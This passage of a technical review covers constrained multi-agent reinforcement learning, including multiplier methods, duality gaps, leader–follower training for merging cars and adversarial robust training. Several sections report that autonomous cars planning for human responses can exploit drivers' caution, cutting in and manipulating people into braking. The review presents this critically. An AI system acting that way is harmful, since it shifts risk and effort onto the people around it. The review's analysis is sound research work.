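The better choice changes from "both fast" to "both slow" as λ rises past 1. An algorithm that finds the best policy for each value of λ will therefore keep switching between the two as λ rises and falls.

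Smaller policy updates don't solve this. The best independent policy, with both probabilities at 0.71, is a fixed point of the learning process only at λ ≈ 1.59. It is unstable even there, because although neither lorry can improve the Lagrangian by changing alone, it improves if both become slightly more likely to go fast or both become slightly less likely. With an ordinary multiplier update, the pair can drift away from this policy. The proportional term of a PID controller can keep them there (in this game, a gain above about 1.4 is enough if the updates are small), but they still earn only 1.09.

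Chen and colleagues analyse a multiplier method that outputs the policies from one randomly chosen training round. As the number of rounds grows, any shortfall in average reward relative to the best independent policy shrinks towards zero, but their bound on constraint violation, weighted by the largest multiplier allowed, shrinks only to twice the duality gap.

In the lorry game, both lorries go fast in about half the rounds and slow in the other half, so the average reward is 1.5 and the average cost is 0.5, which meets the budget. But each round has either a cost of twice the budget or a reward of only 1. To reproduce the average, both lorries must load their policies from the same randomly chosen round, which amounts to a shared coin toss. If each picks its own round, each goes fast half the time independently of the other, and their average reward is only 0.75, less than if they always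 went slow.

Chen and colleagues also propose a method without multipliers. If any constraint is violated by more than a set tolerance, the agents update their policies to reduce that violation. Otherwise, they update to increase reward. In the lorry game, if both lorries start with the same probability of going fast and it is above one third, that probability rises to the budget limit and stays close to 0.71. If it starts below one third, the lorries end up always going slow.

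This method introduces its own error because each agent estimates the advantage of its action separately. When both lorries go fast half the time, their average reward is 0.75. Going fast together earns 1.25 more than that, but each lorry estimates an advantage of only 0.25 for going fast. The two estimates add up to 0.5, less than half the joint advantage. The error disappears only if the agents' separate advantages always add up to the joint one.

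Which method works better depends on the game. In one of Chen and colleagues' games, the multiplier method produces only infeasible policies, while the direct method gets close to the optimum. In another, the multiplier method finds the optimum in one round, but the direct method never reaches a feasible policy from some starting points.

### When the agents have different rewards

The same difficulty affects some games in which agents pursue their own goals. A potential game has a single function Φ such that whenever any one agent changes its policy, that agent's expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Some models of traffic congestion are potential games.

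*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) adds shared constraints to Markov potential games. It proves that a policy that maximises the potential Φ within the constraints is a generalised Nash equilibrium. It also shows that penalising cost with a multiplier produces an unconstrained potential game. This makes multipliers attractive, since good algorithms for unconstrained potential games already exist.

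However, strong duality can fail here too. Alatur and colleagues' counterexample is the lorry game with 2 added to every reward. The best independent reward is then 3.09, below the dual value of 3.5. At λ = 1 the dual problem has two deterministic solutions. "Both slow" satisfies the constraint, but "both fast" has a cost of 1 and violates it, so an algorithm that returns a solution to the dual problem may return an unsafe one.

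This can happen even without a duality gap. If one dispatcher chose both roads, strong duality would hold, but "both fast" and "both slow" would still tie at λ = 1. The best policy within the budget is an even mixture of the two, and λ alone doesn't determine the proportions. Khan and Subramanian (2023) acknowledge in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* that, with their own method too, a policy that is optimal at the correct multiplier may break the constraints.

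Alatur and colleagues avoid multipliers. Their algorithm starts from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent works out its best allowed response to the others, but only the agent with the most to gain changes its policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount.

Because each change stays within the constraints, the agents remain safe, at least when they know the game's rules and rewards, but the result can still be disappointing. If both lorries start by going fast half the time, one switches to always going fast. The other must then keep going fast only half the time, because going fast more often would break the budget. Neither can improve alone, and they earn 1, less than the 1.09 they could earn independently.

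Learning an unknown game this way also takes more data if the agents must stay safe while they explore. With a simulator they can query freely, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. With safe exploration, and under additional assumptions, it grows as 1/ε⁵. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32.

### Positive results and the policies they cover

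Several papers reach more favourable conclusions about multipliers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the agents may share and what counts as a solution. However, two of the strong duality theorems do not hold for independent agents in the way they first appear to.

Khan and Subramanian's 2023 paper states that strong duality holds for teams whose members see different things and randomise "without any common randomness". A lorry game played once contradicts this. The proof relies on a minimax theorem that needs a convex set of policies, but the set it uses, of independent mixtures in which each agent privately draws a policy at the start, is not convex. Averaging "always both fast" with "always both slow" gives the shared coin toss, which is not an independent mixture. Averaging each lorry's probabilities separately stays within the set, but the Lagrangian at λ =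 1 then falls from 1.5 at both ends to 1 in the middle, so it does not have the shape the theorem requires.

Khan and Subramanian (2025) correct their earlier account in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, saying that independent randomisation generally produces a non-convex set, so strong duality may fail. They prove that it makes no difference whether agents randomise independently at every step or each draw a complete policy before starting. Joint mixtures, in which the team draws a combination of policies together, do produce a convex set, but they require a common source of randomness or some communication, such as one agent making the draw and telling the others.

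The policies in a joint mixture can all be deterministic. A fleet could therefore store a list of policy combinations and use a shared random number to choose one before each run. Khan and Subramanian also prove that, with finitely many possible observations, this is equivalent to a coordinator who sees only the information shared by all the agents. At each step, the coordinator sends each agent a rule for turning its private observations into an action.

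Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, state that strong duality holds in potential games if every agent can bring the shared cost strictly below the limit by changing only its own policy, whatever the others do. The lorry game meets this condition, since either lorry can reduce the cost to zero by taking the slow road, yet it has a duality gap of 0.41.

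The explanation seems to be that the paper's dual problem maximises only over policies that already satisfy the constraint. For those policies the best λ is always 0, so the primal and dual values are equal with or without the condition. But this version is no easier to solve than the original problem. The paper's algorithm instead solves an unconstrained game for each value of λ, and that version has the duality gap.

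Feng and colleagues prove that their algorithm's errors in reward and cost shrink as training continues, except for an error from solving each game only approximately. Like Chen and colleagues' method, the algorithm outputs a randomly chosen training round, so the agents must all use the same draw. The guarantee is best read as applying to the average over that draw, because in the lorry game the individual rounds can keep switching between "both fast" and "both slow".

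*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers a different kind of game, in which two opponents compete for the same reward. Each player's next state depends only on that player's own state and action. The shared constraint limits the sum of two costs, one for each player's own behaviour, so it cannot cover collisions, which need a cost that depends on both players' actions together.

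The lorries would still have this problem if the total cost were the sum of their separate costs. Suppose each incurs a cost of 0.5 whenever it takes the fast road. With the shared coin toss, they still earn 1.5 within the budget, but lorries that choose independently now do best by always going slow, so the gap grows to 0.5. The competitive game avoids the problem because its solution is an equilibrium, which doesn't have to be the best joint policy.

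In that setting, the bounds on total regret (the shortfall relative to the equilibrium) and total violation both grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Running a hundred times as many episodes therefore cuts the bound on average violation by a factor of ten, ignoring logarithmic terms. The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution. Shie Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009 that if the costs can also change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee such slow growth for both totals, even against a fixed opponent.

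In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* (2025), each agent has its own multipliers and its own constraints, which can depend on what the other agents do. The agents repeatedly solve the unconstrained game at their current multipliers. This produces a nonstationary Nash solution, which is a sequence of policies that changes over time, so individual policies in the sequence may violate the constraints.

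| Result | What it covers | What it means for independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Cooperative teams with product policies | The gap can be positive |
| Alatur and colleagues | Potential games with product policies | The gap can be positive, and a dual solution can be unsafe |
| Khan and Subramanian, 2023 | Teams with no common randomness | The stated theorem fails in a single lorry game |
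| Khan and Subramanian, 2025 | Teams with and without common randomness | Joint mixtures restore convexity |
| Feng and colleagues | Potential games with a random choice of training round | The agents must share the choice |
| *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization* | Two opponents with separate dynamics and additive costs | They approach an equilibrium on average over episodes |
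| *The Lagrangian Method* | Policies that change over time | The solution is the whole sequence |

*Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives another conditional result, for games in which the agents are unsure of the environment's rules. The method replaces the equilibrium problem with an easier one and solves that using multiplier updates. It recovers an exact equilibrium if the easier problem is a tight approximation.

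### Giving the agents the multiplier

A policy that changes over time can take the place of a coin toss. If the lorries go fast on odd-numbered trips and slow on even-numbered ones, they earn 1.5 on average at an average cost of 0.5. They only need to agree on which trip they are on.

State augmentation gives the policy the current multiplier, λ, as an extra input. Miguel Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed it for single agents in 2021. During training, the agent learns what to do at many values of λ. During operation, the policy's parameters stay fixed while λ continues to rise and fall with the measured cost.

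In the lorry game, the learned rule would be to go fast when λ is below 1 and slow when it is above. Suppose λ starts at 0.9 and changes by 0.4 × (cost − 0.5) after each trip. On the first trip both lorries go fast, the cost is 1 and λ rises to 1.1. On the next both go slow, the cost is 0 and λ returns to 0.9. The cost averages 0.5, as required, because of the same switching that made a single saved policy unreliable.

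This works only if the lorries have the same value of λ. Suppose the first starts at 0.9 and the second at 1.1. The first goes fast, the second goes slow, and they get no reward. Both values then fall by 0.2, so both lorries go fast on the next trip, and then the values return to where they started. The average cost is still 0.5, but the average reward drops from 1.5 to 1. Each lorry follows the correct rule and measures the cost accurately, so the loss comes entirely from the difference in their starting values.

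The method also needs enough trips for the costs to average out, so it is poorly suited to a one-off encounter with a stranger. A human driver has no copy of λ, so changing λ can't coordinate that driver with the car.

### What the penalty term actually limits

Alternating trips and shared coin tosses both satisfy the budget on average. The ordinary penalty λ(C − d) controls only that average, and two coordination methods with the same average can carry very different risks.

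Suppose the lorries make 100 trips per run, with a budget of 50 for the total cost. They could toss one coin at the start and follow the same plan for the whole run, as in a joint mixture, toss a new coin before every trip, or alternate between plans.

| How the lorries coordinate | Average total cost | Runs with a total above 65 | Average total in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss per run | 50 | 50% | 100 |
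| One coin toss per trip | 50 | about 0.1% | about 59 |
| Alternating | 50 | 0% | 50 |

The penalty is the same for all three because each meets the budget exactly on average. But with one toss per run, half of all runs use twice the budget.

Daniel Tabas and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the standard penalty enforces only a weak form of safety, and that changing the penalty term can enforce stronger forms. To allow a total above 65 in at most one run in a hundred, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to each such run and set a budget of 0.01. This would rule out the single coin toss but allow the other two methods.

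Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, known as the conditional value at risk. For the worst 10%, the penalty can use

t + 10 × max(0, total cost − t)

where t is an adjustable threshold. The smallest average that any choice of t can give is the conditional value at risk, so training adjusts t along with the policies. With one coin toss per run, t = 100 gives 100, as in the table.

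Both changes make the cost of an action depend on what has already happened in the run. Going fast together matters more when the total is 65 than when it is 10. The agents therefore need the running total as an input, and if they see different totals, they may again make different choices.

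## Training a leader to plan for a follower's response

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian improve one agent's policy while treating the other agents' current behaviour as given. But a driver on the main road who would rather not brake will usually brake if a car is already pulling out, so the merging car's choice affects q, the probability that the other driver yields.

A leader–follower model includes this response. It is also called a Stackelberg model, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who proposed it, and economists often use it for two competing firms. The leader commits to an action a₁. The follower observes it and chooses its best response, BR(a₁), the action that maximises its own payoff u₂(a₁, a₂). Knowing this, the leader chooses the a₁ that maximises

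u₁(a₁, BR(a₁))

The resulting pair of actions is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

*Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which both players benefit when the leader commits first. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
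| B | 30, 0 | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |

If the leader commits to A, the follower's best response is X and the leader gets 20. Committing to B leads to Y and a payoff of 10, and committing to C leads to Z and a payoff of 5, so the leader picks A. Both players do better at A–X than at either Nash equilibrium, B–Y or C–Z. However, A–X is not itself a Nash equilibrium. It depends on a binding commitment, because a leader that could still change its action after the follower chose X would switch to B and get 30.

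In the merging example, the order of commitment also determines which of the many equilibria described earlier the cars reach, though they still have to agree on who leads. If the merging car leads, it always goes, and the main-road car has to yield 95% of the time. If the main-road car leads, it never yields, and the merging car may go only 5% of the time.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids that problem by assigning the leader role through an input to the controller, which isn't possible with a human driver. When the follower has two equally good responses, the controller plans for the one that is better for the leader. This convention is standard but optimistic on a road, since it assumes that a driver who is indifferent between braking and holding speed will brake.

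### Learning the follower's response

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Bi-AC, learns both roles from experience. The follower has a policy network that takes the leader's action as an extra input. The leader has a critic that estimates its future reward for each pair of actions. The leader uses the follower's network to predict the response to each action it could take, then picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Each agent has a copy of the critic and the follower's network, so both can work out the same pair of actions without exchanging messages, provided they observe the same state.

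In the game above, Bi-AC reached A–X in every run, and five other algorithms never did. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on a simulated highway merge, with the main-lane car as leader. The first car through earned 50 and the second earned 10, while a crash gave each car −10. The last column here comes from the runs in which neither car went first, which the researchers attribute to crashes.

| Algorithm | Main-lane car first | Merging car first | Crash |
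|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-AC | 72.2% | 25.2% | 2.6% |
| Independent learners (I-DQN) | 58.2% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| MADDPG | 37.5% | 60.2% | 2.3% |
| TD3 | 38.6% | 55.1% | 6.3% |

Bi-AC was the most consistent about which car went first, but it crashed more often than the independent learners, which had no model of each other. The rewards help to explain why crashes persisted, since going first earns 40 more than going second, while crashing earns 20 less than going second. A car that maximises expected reward should therefore try to go first whenever the chance of a crash is below two-thirds.

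### Giving each agent a budget

Zheng and Gu keep Bi-AC's two levels and add costs. With one cost per agent, their problem is

leader: maximise J₁(π₁, π₂\*) subject to C₁(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ d₁

follower: π₂\* maximises J₂(π₁, π₂) subject to C₂(π₁, π₂) ≤ d₂

The follower solves its problem given the leader's policy π₁. The leader's cost is calculated using the predicted response π₂\*, so a leader that appears to be within its budget may exceed it if the follower responds differently.

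For small sets of actions, Zheng and Gu propose Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning (CSQ), which checks every pair of leader and follower actions. For each leader action, it discards the follower actions whose estimated future cost exceeds the follower's budget and selects the remaining one with the highest follower reward. It then discards the leader actions that would put the leader over budget and picks the best remaining one for the leader.

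Suppose a car on the main road leads, a car on the side road follows, and both have a budget of 0.05. The estimates below are invented, and the expected cost is the same for both cars.

| Leader, follower | Leader's reward | Follower's reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up, go | 10 | 9 | 0.20 |
| Speed up, wait | 9 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Slow down, go | 6 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Slow down, wait | 5 | 4 | 0.01 |

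Without budgets, the follower goes whatever the leader does, so the leader speeds up and the expected cost is 0.20. With budgets, CSQ rules out "go" when the leader speeds up, so the follower waits. The leader still speeds up, so the fall in expected cost to 0.01 comes entirely from the follower waiting. If the real follower is a driver who goes anyway, the expected cost is again 0.20, and the leader would have done better to slow down.

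CSQ applies the limit to each decision and never randomises, so it can miss out on reward when the budget only limits the average cost. In the lorry game from the previous section, it would always discard "both fast", since that pair has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5. The lorries would then always go slow and earn 1. If the leader instead tossed a coin to choose its speed, and the follower saw that choice and copied it, the average reward would rise to 1.5.

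### The leader's gradient

Listing pairs doesn't work for steering and throttle, which vary continuously. Zheng and Gu's second algorithm, CS-MADDPG, adapts MADDPG and gives each agent a policy network that outputs one definite action:

a₁ = μ₁(o₁)

a₂ = μ₂(o₂, a₁)

Here o₁ and o₂ are the agents' own observations. The follower's network takes the leader's action as an input, as in Bi-AC. During training, central critics estimate the leader's future reward Q₁ and future cost G₁ from the full state and both actions. The leader tries to maximise

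L₁ = Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) − λ₁[G₁(s, a₁, a₂) − d₁]

Its action affects L₁ directly and also through a₂. By the chain rule, the slope is

dL₁/da₁ = ∂Q₁/∂a₁ + (∂μ₂/∂a₁)(∂Q₁/∂a₂) − λ₁[∂G₁/∂a₁ + (∂μ₂/∂a₁)(∂G₁/∂a₂)]

The factor ∂μ₂/∂a₁ measures how much the follower changes its action when the leader changes its own. Multiplying the whole slope by the gradient of μ₁ with respect to the leader's parameters gives the training update.

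Suppose a₁ and a₂ are the two cars' accelerations, the cost is a₁ + a₂, and λ₁ is 1. The follower reduces its acceleration by half of any increase in the leader's, so ∂μ₂/∂a₁ = −0.5. The leader's reward rises by 0.8 per unit of its own acceleration and doesn't depend on the follower's.

| | Slope of reward | Slope of cost | Slope of L₁ | Leader's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower held fixed | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | Slow down |
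| Response counted | 0.8 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | +0.3 | Speed up |

With a step size of 0.1, accounting for the follower's response makes the leader increase its acceleration by 0.03, with a predicted cost increase of 0.015. If the real driver doesn't brake, the cost rises by 0.03, L₁ falls by 0.006, and the leader should have slowed down instead.

More generally, if the follower brakes by k times the leader's extra acceleration, the slope is k − 0.2, so the leader speeds up whenever it expects k to exceed 0.2. Overestimating k causes the same kind of harm as overestimating q, and λ₁ can correct for it only during training.

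Some of the formulas printed in the CS-MADDPG paper are wrong, so anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to check them first. Equation 19 leaves λ₁ off the second cost term. This makes no difference in the example, where λ₁ is 1, but at λ₁ = 2 the correct slope is −0.2 and the printed formula gives −0.7. Equation 20, which gives the slope used to update λ₁, wrongly multiplies the excess cost by λ₁, so a multiplier that starts at 0 would stay at 0. The follower's version has the same mistake. The pseudocode also reverses the sign of the update, which would lower the multiplier when the cost is over budget. These look like write-up errors, and the code used in the experiments may well be correct.

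### Tests with two vehicles

Zheng and Gu tested both algorithms in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, with one leader and one follower in each scenario. On the first three roads, a vehicle received a reward of 2 for keeping its speed between 8 and 12, plus 10 for finishing first or 5 for finishing second. A vehicle that collided incurred a cost of 5. On the racetrack, the vehicles moved at constant speed and received more reward the closer they stayed to the centre of a lane.

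| Scenario | Method and baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | CSQ; Bi-AC | No collisions after convergence, against about 10% for Bi-AC |
| Roundabout | CSQ; Bi-AC | Higher reward and fewer collisions than Bi-AC |
| Intersection without lights | CS-MADDPG; Bi-AC, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Reward close to MACPO's, with a slight safety advantage |
| Racetrack | CS-MADDPG; Bi-AC, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Several times the reward of the other methods |

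The leader usually did better than the follower. In the roundabout, for example, it often accelerated into the shorter inner lane, which left the follower with the outer one.

These results don't show how much it helps to model the other agent. Bi-AC also plans for the follower's response, so the merging and roundabout results mainly show the benefit of adding a constraint. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian do have constraints, but CS-MADDPG differs from them in at least three ways:

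- the leader's gradient includes the follower's response;
- the follower receives the leader's action before choosing its own;
- the underlying algorithm, MADDPG, reuses old experience, while the other two collect new experience for each round of updates.

The second difference could matter a lot, as it did in the earlier example of a main-road car that announces whether it will yield. Zheng and Gu attribute the racetrack result to the follower getting information about the leader's action, which lets it avoid collisions sooner. This advantage comes from communication and would remain even if the leader ignored the follower's response.

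Two further experiments would help separate the effect of the leader's planning from that of the follower seeing the leader's action. One would train CS-MADDPG with ∂μ₂/∂a₁ set to zero in the leader's gradient, while the follower still received the leader's action. The other would add the first agent's action to the second agent's observation in MACPO. If both matched the full method, the leader's planning would have contributed little.

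Zheng and Gu criticise earlier methods for failing to model other agents. CS-MADDPG takes the follower's response into account during training, but its leader then acts on o₁ alone and has no component that predicts what the particular driver in front of it will do. Any assumption about how followers respond is fixed in its weights, just as an assumption about q is fixed in the weights of a MACPO policy. CSQ's leader does calculate the follower's response at run time, but it uses a critic trained with one partner.

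### What the convergence proof assumes

Zheng and Gu prove that CSQ's estimates of future reward converge to fixed values. They treat one round of updates as an operation on a table of estimates. Applying it to any two tables should reduce the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Because γ is below 1, repeated updates shrink the difference towards zero.

A tiny change in the follower's estimates can reverse its choice. Suppose the leader's value is 10 if the follower yields and 0 if it doesn't, and the follower estimates the value of yielding at 5.00 and of not yielding at 4.99. Lowering the first estimate by 0.02 makes the follower stop yielding. The leader's value then drops by 10, so the difference grows 500-fold instead of shrinking.

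The proof excludes such cases by assuming that every state has a global optimum throughout training. Under this assumption, the equilibrium gives the leader its highest payoff among all safe pairs of actions, so the follower's preferences never force the leader to accept a lower one. The theorem does not list this assumption. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption for Bi-AC, but they call it strong and say it may not hold even at the start of training.

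The convergence proof's assumption fails in the paper's own table game, where the leader gets 20 at the equilibrium A–X but would get 30 at B–X. Bi-AC still reached A–X every time, so the assumption isn't necessary for convergence, but the proof doesn't explain why the algorithm converges without it.

Safety adds two more assumptions. Each agent must have at least one safe action in every state, which rules out a car that is already too close to a stationary lorry to stop. The proof also assumes the same safe sets for both tables it compares, even though CSQ determines those sets from a cost critic that is still learning. If an action's estimated cost falls from 0.051 to 0.049, the action becomes available and can change both agents' choices. Those choices affect what the critic learns, so assuming that the critic settles first isn't enough.

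The argument covers two agents using a table with a separate entry for each state and pair of actions. It doesn't cover the neural networks that CSQ uses in practice, or CS-MADDPG's gradient updates. Researchers are still working on convergence when the players' rewards differ, as in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026).

### More than two agents

Zheng and Gu describe two ways to add agents but tested neither. One, the horizontal version, has several leaders and several followers, and each follower sees every leader's action. Agents on the same level choose simultaneously and settle at a Nash equilibrium among themselves. Two leaders may therefore again have several equilibria to choose from, which is the problem the leader–follower order was meant to remove.

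The vertical version is a chain in which each agent sees the actions of all the agents before it. This fixes a complete order, but prediction errors can build up along the chain. Suppose there are three cars, and each one after the first brakes by half the total acceleration of the cars ahead of it in the order. If the first accelerates by 1, the second chooses −0.5 and the third −0.25, so the leader expects a total of 0.25. If neither of the others responds, the total is 1, four times the forecast. With only two cars, the total would be twice the forecast if the second didn't respond.

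CSQ's list of action combinations also grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a chain in which all levels share one policy model. Its test tasks include merging onto a highway from an on-ramp.

*TSC* (2026), a more recent method for interactive driving, gives each vehicle a local set of leaders, which are nearby vehicles with higher priority. As a follower, the vehicle predicts its leaders' actions and chooses a response. The paper proves that if the follower's critic is accurate and the leaders' policies stay fixed, a training update moves, on average, in the direction of higher predicted reward for the follower. Because the proof concerns predicted reward, it guarantees little about what happens when the follower misjudges a leader.

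A single leader can also face a population of followers. In *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025), the leader's reward depends on how the followers are distributed across states, not on any individual follower's state. This could suit an authority that sets road tolls, but a car about to merge needs information about the driver beside it.

Most of these methods also need a lot of information about the follower. According to *CoNav-UAV* (2026), earlier learning methods require at least one of the following: a follower objective that the leader can differentiate, linear approximations, a known follower objective and known dynamics, or the ability to query the follower's best response. None of this was available in the paper's drone-navigation system, where both agents are large pretrained models. Its training therefore alternates between the two and fits the follower to the current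 leader's instructions, which a carmaker can't do with human drivers.

### Planning for the effect on human drivers

Work on cars that plan for human responses predates these safe MARL algorithms. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, observed that planners usually predict where other drivers will go and then stay out of their way, which makes a car defensive. Their planner instead predicts how a driver would respond to each possible manoeuvre. In simulation, it produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed by hand: merging in front of a driver to slow them down, blocking two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backing up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first.

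The planner assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and makes the best response to it. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons for not solving the full two-player game: solving it takes too much computation, the game usually has many equilibria, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. The simpler model still requires the driver's reward function, which the researchers estimated from demonstrations in a driving simulator.

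Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, derives the same kind of chain-rule gradient that CS-MADDPG uses, but gets the follower's response from the estimated reward function R_H instead of a policy network. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to a₂ is zero. It must stay zero when a₁ changes slightly, which gives

da₂/da₁ = −(∂²R_H/∂a₁∂a₂) / (∂²R_H/∂a₂²)

For example, suppose R_H = −a₂² − a₁a₂. This driver dislikes large changes of speed and accelerating while the other car accelerates. The formula gives −(−1)/(−2) = −0.5, the response in the worked example. The accuracy of the result depends on R_H, which the researchers estimated in advance and used for every driver.

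In a simulator study with ten licensed drivers, participants slowed down, moved sideways or went first more when the car was rewarded for causing that response, though their behaviour didn't match the model exactly. Sadigh says that the model would not work well in adversarial situations, and that some drivers are more aggressive than it predicts and would not brake when the car merges in front of them. The planner's reward penalises collisions, but there is no separate collision budget.

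The case for planning for a follower's response is that ignoring it also has drawbacks. A car that treats people as moving obstacles may never merge, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes the behaviour of a car that plans for drivers' responses as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. Influence can also benefit the other driver, as when the car backs up to let them through.

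The main objection is that the car can exploit people's caution. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. If drivers nearly always brake to avoid a crash, a car that knows this can cut in front of them, leaving them with the inconvenience and much of the work of staying safe. A limit on collisions doesn't prevent this, because the car stays within the limit as long as people keep braking.

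Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, similarly argue that better optimisation can turn cars from too conservative to too aggressive. They add a courtesy term, which penalises the car for any increase it causes in the other driver's cost. Suppose that, in the worked example, braking raises the follower's cost by 0.5 per unit of the leader's acceleration. If the leader gives this increase a weight of w, its slope becomes 0.3 − 0.5w, so it speeds up only if w is below 0.6.

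Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) had 21 people share a simulated two-lane highway with an automated car, where the person and the car each needed to move into the other's lane. They tried six settings for how much the car favoured its own reward over the person's, and both vehicles merged faster when it balanced the two.

Drivers can also stop responding once they have seen the same tactic several times. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a driver slows down behind an automated car that brakes for no apparent reason, then drives around it the next time they meet. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person encountered an automated car 36 times, across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car treated every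 encounter as a new leader–follower game and earned reward for slowing the person down. Its penalty for a collision was 10, while participants lost 100 points, which gave it an incentive to rely on their greater caution.

Online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. Drivers in the simulator also made significantly more progress. They had practised without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change. The study didn't measure collision rates, but a leader trained on drivers with k = 0.5 will keep speeding up after k has fallen below 0.2, where the leader should start to slow down.

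Sagheb and colleagues address the problem of outdated forecasts with a model that accounts for how the car's current actions affect the person's later responses, and that updates as the person changes. In studies with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving alongside a simulated car, this approach maintained influence on people across more than 25 encounters better than existing methods did. However, a car that is better at keeping people cautious can also exploit their caution for longer.

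## Guarding against wrong predictions

Better agent models make fewer wrong predictions, but no model covers every driver a car will meet. Designers can protect against wrong predictions during training, by preparing the policy for the most harmful behaviour other agents might show, or on the road, by checking each action just before the car takes it. Either way, they have to make an assumption about how badly another driver might behave.

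### Training against an adversary

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, use merging to explain why random noise is a poor model of other drivers. An aggressive merge may provoke a driver to block, while hesitation may prompt others to speed up and close the gap. They therefore represent everything outside the agent's control as an adversarial policy π̄, which chooses an action ā at every step. The next state is

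s′ = f(s, a, ā) + noise

where the algorithm has to learn f from data. Safety enters as a score J_u that must stay at or above a floor b, instead of a cost that must stay below a budget. With J_r as total reward, the problem is

maximise over π: min over π̄ of J_r(π, π̄)

subject to: min over π̄ of J_u(π, π̄) ≥ b

The minimum reward and the minimum safety can come from different adversaries, since the behaviour that reduces the agent's reward most may not be the most dangerous. This is a problem for multiplier methods, which look for one adversary that minimises the sum of reward and weighted safety.

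Suppose the other driver has two possible responses to a merging policy, and the multiplier is 20. The numbers are invented.

| Other driver's response | Reward | Safety above the floor | Reward + 20 × safety | Reward − 20 × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks early | 2 | 0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Cuts in late | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The policy is safe enough whether the driver cuts in or blocks, but its guaranteed reward is only 2. A multiplier method would value the policy at 5, because the weighted sum is lowest when the driver cuts in. When the driver blocks, the policy has safety to spare, and the sum counts this as a bonus that offsets the lower reward.

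Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm, RHC-UCRL, removes the bonus by penalising only violations:

J_r − λ max(0, b − J_u)

The lowest value is now 2, which is correct. The weight λ stays fixed and has to be large. If a policy falls 0.1 short of the floor but earns 10 more reward than a policy that meets it, it still scores higher at any λ below 100. The experiments set λ to 30 and 50.

RHC-UCRL learns the dynamics f with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. In each episode, it first chooses the agent's policy, assuming the most favourable dynamics that fit the data and the most harmful adversary. It then chooses an adversary policy to oppose the agent's, assuming the least favourable dynamics that fit the data. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 12 metres after a merge, give or take 4. The agent plans for a gap of 16 metres, so it is willing to try the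 merge, while the adversary looks for the most damaging behaviour if the gap were 8. The algorithm then runs both policies together, and the resulting data narrow the range of predicted gaps.

This optimism applies to safety as well as reward, so the agent may try manoeuvres that turn out to be unsafe. If the dynamics are easy enough to learn, the theorem guarantees that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, as does the total reward lost relative to the best robust policy. The average violation therefore shrinks towards zero, and very safe episodes don't offset dangerous ones in that average. But the theorem counts only violations against adversaries that the algorithm chose. Its bounds also contain a factor raised to the power of the episode length. If that factor is 2, an episode of 20 steps multiplies the bound by more than a million.

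The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated range with high probability. It also assumes that the dynamics, the reward, the safety score and both policies change smoothly, so that a small change in the situation can't cause a sudden jump. This second assumption often fails in traffic. A safety score jumps at the moment of impact if it records only whether the cars crashed, and a driver's behaviour jumps if they brake for a gap of 10 metres but not for one of 11. The assumption also fails in one of the paper's tests, where the penalty jumps from 0 to 1 when a pendulum drops below a set height.

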